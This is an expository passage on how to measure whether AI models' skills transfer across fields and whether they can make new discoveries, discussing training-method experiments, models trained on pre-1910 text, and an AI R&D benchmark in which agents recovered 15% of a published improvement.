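Experiments on transfer are better evidence than correlations because researchers change one skill and measure the effect on others. In 2025 Maggie Huan and colleagues evaluated more than 20 models trained to reason and found that most that did well in mathematics had not improved in other subjects. They then trained copies of one model on the same kind of mathematical problems in two ways. Copies trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, transferred their improvement to other subjects fairly well, while copies trained to imitate worked solutions often lost some of their general abilities.

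So the same skill can be more or less separate from the others, depending on how a model acquired it. This makes it hard to infer the structure of research from the behaviour of current models. The results slightly support the bounded-skills view, since the imitating copies improved at one thing while getting worse at others. But these problems had known answers, and a model might improve with practice on them without becoming able to run a research project.

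A similar experiment could distinguish between two of the explanations for failure on open-ended work. Engineers could train a model on many whole projects in chemistry, with experts grading the results, and then test it on open questions in economics. If it improved only in chemistry, the original failure probably came from a lack of practice in each field. If it improved in economics too, the projects had taught it something more general. Engineers could then test whether it had also become better at running a shop, the result that would matter most to the necessity claim.

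### Discoveries made after a model's training ended

It is hard to test whether a model could have made a great discovery of the past, because the model has already read about it. One solution is to train a model only on text from before the discovery. For example, a model that had read nothing written after 1910 could try to find general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. But much less text survives from before 1910 than developers now use, so a failure might mean only that the model had too little to learn from. A success could also be misleading if the people asking the question used what they know now to guide the model toward the answer, as BACON's programmers did when they chose its columns. The programs that looked for Swanson's fish oil hypothesis in articles from before 1986 were an early and much narrower test of this type, and they too started from a disease that people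 had picked.

It is easier to build a test around a recent discovery that a current model hasn't seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test in which agents must find a new machine learning technique that improves a model as much as one from a recent paper. The recent paper's technique has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes, but the agents were free to find a different one. Their best attempts achieved 15% of the improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

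This test removes some of the confounds by scoring agents on measured improvement instead of a grader's taste, and by giving them a clear goal so they didn't have to decide what was worth asking. They still did badly, which suggests that choosing the question isn't the only difficulty in open-ended research. The agents also had to find their own method, as did the agent that had to build a detector.

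The 15% figure, however, comes from a single technique that is hard to match. It was published because it worked, and many other researchers were presumably looking for improvements at the time and didn't find it. A fairer comparison would give human researchers the same goal and budget and count how many got further than the agents.
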